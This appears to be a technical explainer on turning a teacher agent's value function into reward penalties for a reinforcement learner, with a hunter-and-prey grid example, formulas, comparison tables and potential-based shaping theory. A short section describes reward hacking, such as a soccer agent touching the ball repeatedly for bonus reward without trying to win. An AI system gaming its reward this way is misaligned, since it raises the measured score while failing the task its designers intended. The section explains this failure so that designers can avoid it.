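# Turning a teacher's value function into penalties in a reinforcement learner's reward, and how such rewards are exploited

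## What does it mean to put a teacher's judgements into a learner's reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in some environment, each action brings a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour so that the rewards add up to as much as possible over time. This can take a great many attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to let an agent that has already mastered a task help one that has not. The literature calls the trained agent a teacher, advisor or expert, and the one in training a learner or student. (The teacher can also be a person.)

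A teacher can help by scoring each of the learner's actions and adding the score to the reward, usually as a penalty for actions that the teacher rates poorly. The learner needs no special mechanism for taking advice, because it still maximises reward as before. But that reward now differs from the task's original reward, and this difference causes most of the method's problems.

### The hunter's game

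In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, Reid (2020) tried the idea on a game small enough to work through by hand. A hunter chases prey on a grid. On each step the hunter moves one square up, down, left or right, and the prey moves in a random direction. The hunter receives −1 for each step on which the prey is still free and 0 for the step that catches it, which ends the episode (one round of the game). These numbers are the environment reward, the part of the reward that comes from the task itself.

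The state is the situation in which the hunter chooses a move, described here by four numbers, the coordinates of the hunter and the prey. The action is one of the four moves, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward. Most definitions include a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, and multiply a reward k steps in the future by γ^k. Reid set γ to 1, so all steps count equally and the return is minus the number of steps on which the prey stays free.

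Three more definitions are central to this subject, and Murphy (2024) gives their standard forms in *Reinforcement Learning*. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from state s if the agent follows that policy. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

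For example, suppose that the prey stands still, three squares to the right of the hunter on open ground, and that the hunter's policy is always to step closer. The rewards are −1, −1 and 0, so V is −2, and Q for a step to the right is also −2. A step in any other direction earns −1 and leaves the hunter four squares away, where V is −3, so its Q is −4 and its advantage is −2. The hunter loses one point for the wasted move and another for the extra move needed to make up for it.

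If the discount factor γ were 0, the hunter would count only the next reward, and all four moves in this position would score −1. Setting γ to 1 can cause a different problem in other games. Murphy describes a short corridor where the agent's only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 1, every action there has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so Q doesn't favour shorter routes. The hunter loses one point per step, so shorter routes score higher in its game.

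Reid's hunter learns its Q by Q-learning, an algorithm that, according to Royal Holloway, part of the University of London, first appeared in Christopher Watkins's PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. The hunter keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

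The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is a step size between 0 and 1. The bracket compares the old entry with a newer estimate, the reward just received plus the best value in the table for the next state. If the table held the true optimal values, the bracket would average zero. The amount by which the average differs from zero is called the Bellman residual. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

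But convergence can take a long time. Suppose the table starts at zero and the step size is 0.1, as in Reid. The first time the hunter steps toward a prey three squares away, the entry for that move becomes −0.1, and the first time it steps away, the entry for that move also becomes −0.1. The immediate reward is −1 either way, and the moves differ only in what happens later, which the table does not yet reflect. The values next to the prey settle first, because the catch happens there, then the values two squares out, and so on, with each update closing only a tenth of the remaining gap. A ten-by-ten grid, for example, has 9,900 states with the prey still free and so 39,600 entries to settle. Reid trained the teacher for 20,000 episodes.

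### Where the teacher can step in

After those 20,000 episodes the table holds an estimate of what every move is worth in every state, and making the next hunter start from zero would waste it. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020), a survey of methods for learning from human teachers, sorts the options by the stage of learning at which the advice enters: the reward, the value function, the policy, or the decision about the next action. The same scheme fits teachers that are trained agents, and the best-known work with those teachers began with advice about the learner's next action.

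In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), the teacher names an action and the learner takes it. The teacher can do this only a fixed number of times, called the advice budget, mainly because Torrey and Taylor hoped eventually to teach human players, who have limited patience. The teacher and learner need to share only a set of actions, so they can run different algorithms and represent the game differently. In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice over 1,000 training episodes, or about half the number of steps in a single well-played episode. This could still speed up learning significantly. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the scheme, including the budget, in much the same terms.

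With so little advice to give, timing matters, and this is where the teacher's Q comes in. Torrey and Taylor measured the importance of a state by its value gap, the teacher's Q for the best action minus its Q for the worst. If the gap is small, any move will do. If it is large, a piece of advice is well spent. (In the hunter's game with a motionless prey the gap is 2 on every open square, so the measure would pick out nothing. Pac-Man, where one wrong turn can end the game, suits it better.)

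Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the value gap to reward the teacher, rather than the learner, so that the teacher would learn when to give advice. Each time the teacher gave advice, it received the difference between its Q for the best action and its Q for the action the learner was about to take, or for the worst action if the learner did not announce its intention. It received no reward when it gave no advice.

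Most of the benefit came from having advice at all, some from saving it for important states, and very little from learning when to give it. A learner with a crude representation of Pac-Man averaged 1,485 points over 1,000 training episodes on its own. It averaged 1,910 when the teacher spent its advice budget at the start, 2,027 when the teacher used a hand-tuned threshold on the value gap, and 2,048 when the teacher had learned its own timing without knowing the learner's intentions. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

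Both of these schemes leave the game's reward unchanged, which limits the harm a bad teacher can do. Zhan and Taylor (2015), in *Online Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning Domains*, proved that Q-learning still converges after a finite amount of advice, even if the advice is poor. This is because neither the reward nor the maximum in the bracket of the update rule depends on who chose the action. Advice changes which entries the learner updates and when, but not the values those entries move toward.

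Their experiment used a chain of 50 states with the same rewards as the hunter's game, −1 a step and 0 on arrival, and a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice. Over all of training, learners with an optimal teacher collected −29,007 on average, learners with no teacher −42,355, and learners whose teacher always pointed the wrong way −43,965. The good teacher saved many steps and the bad one wasted some, but by the last episode the three groups scored almost the same, at −53.99, −54.13 and −54.28.

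### Changing the reward itself

Reid objected that such schemes treat advice as a special case, when it could be one more signal from the environment. The alternative was to leave the learning algorithm alone and subtract something from the reward whenever the teacher's Q rates the learner's move poorly. In general notation the learner receives

r′ = r + F

where r is the environment reward, F is the shaping reward and r′, their sum, is the shaped reward. Najar and Chetouani write the same formula for a human teacher who hands out the extra reward directly.

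Any algorithm that maximises reward can use r′ without being changed, whether it stores values in a table, trains a neural network to estimate Q, or adjusts its policy directly without computing values. The learner also doesn't need a rule for when to follow the teacher and when to act on what it has learned itself.

The teacher's judgements can also speed up learning. Suppose the teacher subtracts 10 points for a step away from the prey. The first update for that move then yields −1.1 instead of −0.1, so the hunter has a reason to prefer the better move after trying each once. Without the penalty, this information would have to spread outward from the catch one square at a time. Najar and Chetouani point out that the effect can also spread beyond that step, because the learner treats the extra reward like any other. Q-learning updates a move's value using the highest-valued move in the next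 state, so a bonus spreads back to the states that lead up to it, but a penalty does so only if the learner cannot avoid it.

That spreading can cause problems. A teacher's Q is already a sum over future rewards, so a learner that received Q itself as a reward would count the same later steps many times. This is one reason to use differences in Q between actions instead. Some researchers have concluded that a judgement on an action is closer to a value than to a reward. Najar and Chetouani cite work by Knox and Stone, who trained agents on human feedback and found that a discount factor of zero for that feedback worked better, so that the learner used each judgement on its own and did not add up future ones.

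The bigger risk is that the learner maximises the sum, r′, which doesn't distinguish the task's reward from the teacher's. Zhan and Taylor's guarantee does not carry over, because r′ replaces r in the update for as long as the teacher keeps scoring. Q-learning still converges just as reliably, but to the best behaviour under r′. Murphy notes that adding a shaping reward F can in general change which policy is optimal, although one of the right form does not.

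### Exploiting the teacher and being misled by it

A learner can do badly under a shaped reward in two quite different ways, and both can look the same on a learning curve.

The learner may exploit the added term by collecting shaping reward without doing the task. Murphy's example is a soccer agent that earns a little extra reward for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly without trying to win. In the hunter's game, a large enough bonus for approved moves would make a free prey worth more than a caught one. This is a case of reward hacking, the general term for raising the measured reward while doing worse at the intended task.

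The teacher may also mislead the learner. Suppose the teacher stopped training too early and wrongly rates the direct step toward the prey from one square as a blunder, with a penalty of 10. The direct route then returns −12 instead of −2. A detour of two extra steps returns −4, so the hunter takes the detour, and more training won't change that. The hunter is following the teacher's mistaken recommendation, not exploiting a loophole in the reward.

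A teacher can mislead a learner even when its Q is accurate. Fachantidis and colleagues observe that Q(s,a) is the value of an action only if the learner goes on to follow the teacher's policy. In their example, a person playing Pac-Man for short-term survival takes a hint from a far-sighted teacher. The hint may be the first move of a plan the player will never carry out, in which case the player would have been better off without it. In their experiments, some pairings of teacher and learner scored below the same learner alone, including one in which both used a discount factor of 0.2. Those experiments limited the teacher to 1,000 pieces of advice and left the reward unchanged, whereas a misjudgement built into the reward has no such limit.

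The two failures can be told apart by imagining the same shaping reward computed from a flawless Q that fits the learner. If the bad behaviour would disappear, the teacher was at fault, but if it would remain, the fault lies in how the designer turned judgements into rewards, and training the teacher further will not help. For example, a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball will keep touching it however well the teacher understands the game.

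In practice, the teacher's error and the learner's exploit can be the same event. A learner that searches widely for reward tends to end up in the states where the teacher's Q is wrong in its favour, because r′ looks best there. This is probably a greater danger with bonuses than with penalties. A teacher that only subtracts reward can at worst leave a bad move unpunished, and the hunter still loses a point for the step.

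## How is a teacher's value function turned into penalties?

The conversion is a table lookup that runs on every step of the learner's training. In the hunter's game, Reid did it like this:

1. Train the teacher with Q-learning.
2. Freeze its table. From here on, the same move in the same state always draws the same penalty, however the learner develops.
3. Start a learner with a table of its own and let it take an action a in state s.
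4. Look up the teacher's row for s, which holds one Q value for each of the four moves. The row belongs to s and not to the next state s′, because the penalty judges the choice the learner had.
5. Compute a penalty P(s,a) from that row and subtract it, so that the learner receives r′ = r − P(s,a).
6. Update the learner's table with the ordinary Q-learning rule, using r′ where r used to be.

Nearly all the design choices are in the fifth step.

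### Three penalties from one row

Q_T is the teacher's frozen table. In the formulas below, max is the highest value in a row, and argmax is the action, or set of actions, with that value. Min and argmin are the equivalents for the lowest value. C is the penalty weight, which Reid set to 10 in the main runs.

The any-deviation penalty charges a fixed amount whenever the learner does not take a top-rated action:

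P(s,a) = C if a ∉ argmax_b Q_T(s,b), otherwise 0

The worst-action penalty charges the same amount, but only for a bottom-rated action:

P(s,a) = C if a ∈ argmin_b Q_T(s,b), otherwise 0

The proportional penalty grows with the gap between the best action and the one the learner took:

P(s,a) = C × [ max_b Q_T(s,b) − Q_T(s,a) ]

Reid's printed formulas differ from these and contain two slips. First, they use max and min where they need argmax and argmin, so they compare an action with a value. Reid numbers the moves 0 to 3, so a move number can't equal a Q-value of −3. Taken literally, the formulas would apply the any-deviation penalty to every move and the worst-action penalty to none.

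The second slip is a sign error. The proportional term is printed as C × [Q_T(s,a) − max Q_T(s,b)], which is never positive. Reid subtracts this term from the reward, so a move two points worse than the best would earn −1 + 20 = 19. Reid describes the term as an additional cost, and the learner did learn to catch the prey, so the slip is probably only in the formula, not the code.

### A worked example

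Suppose the hunter is on the left edge of the grid, away from the corners, and a motionless prey is two columns to the right and two rows up. Moving right or up brings the hunter closer, and each move has a Q of −3. Moving left hits the wall and wastes a step, so its Q is −4. Moving down takes the hunter away from the prey, so its Q is −5. The environment reward is −1 for all four moves.

With C = 10, the three schedules give these results. Each cell shows the penalty first and the shaped reward after the arrow.

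| Move | Teacher's Q | Any-deviation | Worst-action | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −3 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| Up | −3 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 | 0 → −1 |
| Left (wall) | −4 | 10 → −11 | 0 → −1 | 10 → −11 |
| Down | −5 | 10 → −11 | 10 → −11 | 20 → −21 |

The any-deviation penalty treats the bump and the step away as equally bad. The worst-action penalty doesn't apply to the bump, so the learner has to discover that bumping wastes a step. Only the proportional penalty preserves the teacher's estimate of how much each move loses. Without a penalty, the bump loses one point and the step away loses two, and the proportional penalty subtracts a further ten times that amount.

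The table assumes that the program counts both right and up as best moves. A program that checks whether the learner's move equals the output of argmax, a function in the Python library NumPy, would count only one of them, because argmax returns only the first position when several values tie for the maximum. Reid numbers down as 0 and right as 1, so right comes before up, and the program would penalise up but not right. The shaped reward for up would then be −11 instead of −1, the same as for walking into the wall.

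Six shortest routes lead to this prey, and the careless version penalizes all of them except right, right, up, up. The hunter can still reach the prey in the fewest moves without a penalty, but it has to learn the software's arbitrary choice of route.

Learned values rarely tie exactly, so handling exact ties correctly does not fully solve the problem. After a finite amount of training, the teacher's values might be −2.98 for right and −3.02 for up, and the any-deviation penalty for up would again be the full 10. It helps to apply the penalty only if Q_T(s,a) falls short of the maximum by more than a small tolerance, such as 0.1. The proportional penalty is less sensitive to these small differences, since a gap of 0.04 produces a penalty of only 0.4.

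Ties for the lowest value in a row cause a similar problem. If the teacher's table started at zero and the teacher never visited some state, that state's row still holds four zeros, so all four moves tie for both best and worst. The any-deviation penalty sensibly applies to none of them, but the worst-action penalty applies to all of them, even though the teacher has learned nothing about the state. A program should skip the penalty when all the values in a row are equal.

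### What the teacher has to supply

The two fixed penalties use only the order of the values in a row. Doubling every Q in the teacher's table would double every proportional penalty but leave the fixed ones unchanged. This makes C harder to choose for the proportional penalty. Gaps between values are small in the hunter's game, but in a game with scores in the thousands, a weight of 10 could make the penalty far outweigh the environment reward.

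Reid argues that the proportional penalty needs advice at every step, and that this probably rules it out where consulting the teacher takes time or money. But under all three schedules, the teacher has to see every move to tell whether it deserves a penalty. The schedules differ in how often the teacher has a penalty to report. The gap is above zero exactly when the learner's move is not a top-rated one, so the proportional and any-deviation penalties apply on the same steps. In the example, a learner moving at random would trigger each of these half the time and the worst-action penalty a quarter of the time. These demands on the teacher matter if it is a person or a large model, but not much if it is a table in the same program.

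Some teachers can only recommend an action. Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, worked with such recommendations in a simulated computer network that the learner had to defend. They used a bonus instead of a penalty. The learner received an extra 2.5 for taking the recommended action, and 1.0 for a different action on the machine that the recommendation concerned. (In their runs the bonus made no noticeable difference to training.)

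Apart from the smaller bonus, this is closely related to the any-deviation penalty. Adding c for the recommended action is the same as adding c on every step and subtracting c whenever the learner takes any other action. If all episodes are equally long, the constant adds the same total to every policy and doesn't affect how they rank. In the hunter's game, episodes vary in length, so the constant rewards the hunter for leaving the prey free.

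A teacher may have a learned policy but no value function. In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues assumed only a policy, so that their method would work whatever algorithm had trained the teacher. According to *Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Differing Action Spaces via Q-Network Representations*, they mapped the learner's state and action to their counterparts in the teacher's task, then computed the extra reward from the probability that the teacher's policy gives to the mapped action in the mapped state.

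### Rewarding changes in the teacher's V

The penalties so far judge an action by looking along a row of Q values. Another approach judges it by where it leads. Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, gave the learner the reward

r′ = r + V_T(s′) − V_T(s)

where V_T is the teacher's value function. The learner gains when it moves to a state the teacher values more highly and loses when it moves to a worse one. With a discount factor the added part becomes F = γV_T(s′) − V_T(s). This is a case of potential-based shaping, the family of shaping rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), in which Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. Shaping of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

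In the example, V_T is −3 where the hunter stands. A step right or up leads to a state worth −2, so F is +1 and the shaped reward is 0. The bump leaves the hunter where it was, so F is 0 and the shaped reward is −1. The step down leads to a state worth −4, so F is −1 and the shaped reward is −2.

These four numbers, 0, 0, −1 and −2, are the teacher's advantages for the four moves. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that whenever the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward is the optimal advantage, and its maximum in every state is 0. The gap between the best Q and the chosen Q, which the proportional penalty uses, is this advantage with its sign reversed. But the proportional penalty multiplies the gap by C and keeps the environment reward of −1, whereas here the advantage replaces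 that reward.

The environment reward r has to stay in the formula. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the value of a state can fall when the agent collects a reward, because the reward no longer lies ahead. In their corridor, where the agent receives +1 for reaching the right-hand end, an optimal teacher's V drops from 1 to 0 on the final step. Without r, the learner would receive a reward of -1 for reaching the goal.

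Their paper contains two errors. The second term should use the teacher's V, as it does in the derivation, but the summary table of methods prints the learner's. The intermediate values along a path cancel only if both terms use the same function. Also, a learner on an optimal path receives exactly r only on steps where r is 0, not on every step as they state. In the corridor, r is 0 on every step but the last. In the hunter's game, the best moves receive 0 where r is −1.

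The value difference also depends on luck, unlike the three penalties. Suppose the prey moves after the hunter, as it does in the actual game, and the teacher's V depends only on the distance between them. The distance returns to four whether the hunter steps closer and the prey steps away, or the hunter steps away and the prey happens to follow. Both moves earn a shaped reward of −1, although the first was right and the second wrong, so the learner has to average over many attempts to tell them apart. A penalty computed from Q avoids this because Q_T(s,a) already averages over everything the prey might do. Knox and colleagues make a similar correction when they measure how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the optimum. When transitions are random, they use V(s) − Q(s,a) so that bad luck does not count as a bad decision.

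In return, the teacher needs only a V. It doesn't need to share the learner's set of actions, as long as it can evaluate the learner's states. Designers can also obtain a V without training a teacher by reinforcement learning. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, learned one from recordings of an expert and used it as a potential a year before Czarnecki and colleagues did. The 2018 paper uses costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise, so its signs are reversed.

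Sun and colleagues also worked out how far ahead the learner still has to plan. With an exact V, it needs to plan only one step, because the move with the best immediate shaped reward is the best move overall. In the example, the best moves, right and up, score 0 and the others score less. If V is off by ε, planning only one step can lead to a loss on the order of εγ/(1−γ). Planning k steps ahead reduces the bound to the order of εγ^k/(1−γ^k). With γ = 0.9, that is 9ε for one step and about 1.4ε for five.

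The same construction works with a language model as the teacher. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, treated the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. They read the teacher's raw scores for the possible next tokens as Q values, and computed

V_T(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q_T(s,a) / β )

where β is a temperature. This is a softened maximum, and it rises when a state offers several good options. For the hunter's row of −3, −3, −4 and −5 it gives about −2.1 with β = 1, and about −2.9 with β = 0.1, close to the ordinary maximum of −3. The shaping reward is α[V_T(s′) − V_T(s)], with α in the role of a penalty weight. Kwon and colleagues chose this over adding the teacher's Q or its log-probabilities directly, because those terms can change which policy is best.

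All these versions keep the teacher fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that recompute the potential during training. One of them, by Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), uses the learner's current value estimate, so it needs no separate teacher. Existing analyses of these changing potentials cover learners that store their values in tables, and do not establish how the methods behave with neural networks. As a precaution, the paper suggests computing the potential from a slowly updated copy of the network.

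### Using the teacher's Q as a potential

A potential over states can't express a preference between two actions except through where they lead. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the idea to potentials over pairs of state and action, Φ(s,a), which lets a designer use the teacher's Q directly by setting Φ = Q_T. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, restate the two forms. Look-ahead advice compares the current pair with the next one:

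F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

Look-back advice compares it with the previous one, written here as s⁻ and a⁻:

F = Φ(s,a) − γ⁻¹Φ(s⁻,a⁻)

Look-ahead advice can give good and bad moves the same shaped reward, which seems strange at first. In the same example with γ = 1, F is the Q of the next move minus the Q of the current one. If the hunter makes the best possible move on the following step, F is −2 − (−3) = +1 for going right now, −3 − (−4) = +1 for bumping into the wall, and −4 − (−5) = +1 for stepping down. Every move therefore receives a shaped reward of 0.

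The learner has to add the missing preference back when it chooses an action. Under Xiao and colleagues' rule, it picks the action with the highest Q_L(s,a) + Φ(s,a), where Q_L is its own table. While that table is all zeros, the learner picks the teacher's favourite move. Without this rule, a learner given the look-ahead reward from a perfect teacher would end up valuing all four moves equally. Look-ahead advice therefore loses some of the appeal of Reid's approach, which doesn't change how the learner chooses.

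A little algebra shows what the learner is really doing. Write S(s,a) for the sum Q_L(s,a) + Φ(s,a). The bracket in the learner's update is

r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γQ_L(s′,a′) − Q_L(s,a) = r + γS(s′,a′) − S(s,a)

provided both terms use the same next action a′. The right-hand side is the update of an ordinary learner with no shaping, whose table is S. Since Q_L starts at zero, S starts at Q_T. For a learner that stores its values in a table, then, look-ahead advice with the teacher's Q amounts to copying the teacher's table and training on from there.

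Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Q-learning with a potential over states likewise matches Q-learning without it when the latter's table starts at the potential's values. They prove the same for soft Q-learning, a variant that also rewards randomness in the policy. Changing the reward instead of the starting values is more useful when the learner is a neural network, because a designer can't set a network's starting values as easily as a table's.

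Look-back advice does put the preference into the reward. With γ = 1 and a motionless prey, any move that brought the hunter to its present square had a Q of −4, made up of −1 for the step and −3 for what remained. F is therefore +1 for right and up, 0 for the bump and −1 for the step down. The shaped rewards, in the same order, are 0, 0, −1 and −2, the same as with the value difference. Look-back advice is also easier to compute during play because the previous action is already available, whereas look-ahead advice can't be computed until the learner has chosen its next action.

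### The forms compared

The last column refers to the shaping reward F alone. The sum of F and the environment reward can be zero or negative even when F is positive, as in the hunter's game.

| Form | What it needs from the teacher | How often it queries the teacher | Can F be positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-deviation penalty | A ranking, or just the top-rated actions | Every step | No, always 0 or −C |
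| Worst-action penalty | A ranking, or just the bottom-rated actions | Every step | No, always 0 or −C |
| Proportional penalty | Q for the chosen action and for the best one | Every step | No |
| Bonus for the recommended action | One recommended action | Every step while the bonus lasts | Yes, and never negative |
| Value difference | V only | Every step, with one new lookup because V_T(s′) serves again on the next step | Yes |
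| Look-ahead advice | Q for the current and next pair, and the whole row when choosing | Every step, after the learner has chosen its next action | Yes |
| Look-back advice | Q for the current and previous pair | Every step, with one new lookup | Yes |

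## When do the penalties leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Potential-based shaping, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), never changes which policy is best, a property called policy invariance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* for any potential Φ, however badly chosen. The theorem covers the value-difference reward but not Reid's three penalties, which don't have the required form. Those penalties still leave the best policy unchanged if the teacher's Q is exact. If it isn't, the harm depends on the penalty weight C and the teacher's mistakes.

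### The telescoping sum

Suppose a designer sets Φ to 50 when the hunter is on a certain square and the prey is still free, and to 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the hunter gains 50 when it steps onto the square and loses 50 when it steps off. The gain and loss cancel, so the hunter can't increase its total reward by visiting the square repeatedly.

The proof does this bookkeeping for every state at once. Along any run of states s_0, s_1, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

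Σ γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

where t runs from 0 to N − 1. The potential of each state in between appears twice, with a plus sign on arrival and a minus sign on departure. Both times it carries the same power of γ, so the two cancel.

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, and the learner can't influence it, because s_0 is where the run starts. So for every policy

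V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, adds that the identities hold for every policy and not only the best one. A policy that comes close to the optimum under the shaped reward therefore comes equally close in the original task. Xiao and colleagues used the same sum to cover tasks where the best policy has to choose at random, for example because the agent can't tell some states apart.

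The slides give another proof of the theorem, using the Bellman equation. Each entry of the optimal Q equals the expected value of the reward plus the discounted best entry in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and regrouping gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ as its solution.

Individual shaping rewards can look wrong even though the total is right. If γ = 0.9 and the teacher values a state at −5, a hunter that bumps into the wall there stays where it is and earns F = 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5, a reward for a wasted move. If it bumps forever, these rewards add up to 5 after discounting. A hunter that goes straight to the prey also collects 5 in shaping rewards, so bumping brings no advantage. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with discounting, every continuous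 potential gives some rewards of the wrong sign. Negative potentials reward small steps backward, and positive ones punish small steps forward.

With γ = 1, as in Reid's experiment, the term Φ(s_N) no longer fades, so the episode has to end in a state whose potential is zero. The slides assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no further reward. This assumption fails if the prey stands still and the hunter keeps bumping into a wall forever. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) instead assumes that the goal is reachable from every state and that every other state gives a negative reward, which suits the game better. The total reward of a hunter that never catches the prey then falls without limit, and no bounded potential can make up for that.

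### The converse holds across tasks, not within one

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward can't be written as a difference of potentials, it changes the optimal policy in at least one task, as Parr (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Shaping*. The proof doesn't show whether it does so in the task at hand. In their abstract, Ng and colleagues write only that other changes to the reward may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the task.

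For example, suppose the hunter loses 5 points each time it bumps into a wall. With γ = 1, no potential can produce this penalty, because a bump leaves the state unchanged and F would have to be 0. But if the prey is motionless, the penalty doesn't change the best behaviour, since bumping was never the best move. If a bump against one wall instead opened a door and saved the hunter three steps, the same penalty would make the hunter walk the long way round.

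A designer who knows nothing about the task can therefore rely only on potentials (and positive rescaling of the reward, which also leaves the best behaviour unchanged). A designer who knows something about the task, or whose teacher does, has more options. The result that only potentials are safe also needs an assumption. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng and colleagues assumed that the task's transitions are complete, and Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022. The earlier result that potentials are safe dates back to work by Porteus in 1975, according to the same notes.

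### Shaping as a head start

If shaping with a potential doesn't change the best behaviour, it can only change how the learner gets there. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the equivalence with starting values mentioned earlier. The proof compares two Q-learners that learn from the same sequence of experiences. The first receives the environment reward plus the shaping reward and starts from some table Q_0(s,a). The second receives only the environment reward but starts from Q_0(s,a) + Φ(s). Every update changes both tables by the same amount.

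The proof is by induction. If the two tables have changed equally so far, both learners' brackets contain γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first learner's from F and the second's from its starting values, so the next update changes both tables equally too. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a row. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on differences within a row, so the two learners behave identically under them. These rules include always taking the best entry, doing so with occasional random moves (ε-greedy), and softmax, which picks better entries with higher probability.

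For a learner that stores its values in a table, a designer could skip the shaping reward and use the teacher's V as the table's starting values. The two are equivalent only if the potential is fixed. Müller and Kudenko note that a potential that changes during training still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but no choice of starting values reproduces its effect.

The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*. With this potential, the optimal value of every state becomes zero, and Parr notes that value iteration, which computes V by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, finishes in one pass if it starts from zero. Ng and colleagues had no teacher and estimated V* by hand. In their grid world an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A trained teacher's V replaces this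 hand-made estimate with a learned one.

Even V* can fail to help if the learner's Q-table has poor initial values. Müller and Kudenko trained Q-learners with Φ = V* on a 25-by-25 grid. When the entries all started at 1, or all at −1, the learners had not converged after 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, the learners converged quickly, though their performance took much longer to settle.

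The learner's initial value estimates matter because the best action in each state now earns exactly 0 and all others earn less. If the estimates start at 1, trying any action lowers its estimate, so the learner has to try them all. If they start at −1, trying nearly any action raises its estimate, so the learner keeps repeating whichever it tried first. The best start is slightly below 0, where only the best action raises its estimate. (The paper gives this value as 0.01, but its argument calls for a negative number.) Policy invariance concerns only the policy that learning eventually reaches, so it is of little help to a learner that hasn't reached that policy after 100,000 steps.

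### All three penalties are safe with a perfect teacher

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much more freedom a designer has in one known environment. They wanted to know which reward functions an observer can't tell apart by watching an optimal agent. Their answer doubles as a test for shaped rewards. A new reward r′ has exactly the same optimal policies as r if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

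E[ r′ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal under r and for no others. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value function. A designer may choose any Ψ at all, pay the optimal actions just enough to reach it and pay the other actions anything less. Potential shaping is one case of this.

Reid's penalties pass the test if the teacher's Q is exact. With Ψ = V*, an optimal action gets no penalty, so its left-hand side still equals V*(s). The left-hand sides for the other actions are already below V*(s), and a penalty can only lower them. This holds for every positive C. The table gives the optimal values in the earlier example, where the hunter stands against the left wall and C = 10.

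| Move | No penalty | Any-deviation | Worst-action | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Up | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Left (wall) | −4 | −14 | −4 | −14 |
| Down | −5 | −15 | −15 | −25 |

Right and up remain optimal in every column, as long as the program counts both as best moves.

### Splitting the proportional penalty into parts

Neither Reid nor the other works cited so far relate the proportional penalty to potentials, so the following derivation is original. It uses only the definition of the Bellman residual, and its results for a perfect teacher agree with the table above.

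Write M(s) for the teacher's best Q in state s, and δ(s,a) for the teacher's Bellman residual. The sign here is the opposite of the bracket in the Q-learning rule, so that a positive δ means the teacher overrates the move:

Q_T(s,a) = E[ r + γM(s′) ] + δ(s,a)

The proportional penalty gives the learner r′ = r + C[Q_T(s,a) − M(s)]. Replace Q_T by the right-hand side above, and in expectation

r′ = (1 + C) r + C[ γM(s′) − M(s) ] + Cδ(s,a)

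The first term is the environment reward, scaled up. The second is potential-based shaping with Φ = C·M. Neither changes which policies are optimal, so any distortion must come from the third term.

If the teacher is exact, δ is zero and M is V*. The optimal value of a state becomes (1 + C)V* − CV*, which is still V*. The gap between any action and the best one is multiplied by 1 + C. In the table, the gaps of 1 and 2 for the two bad moves become 11 and 22.

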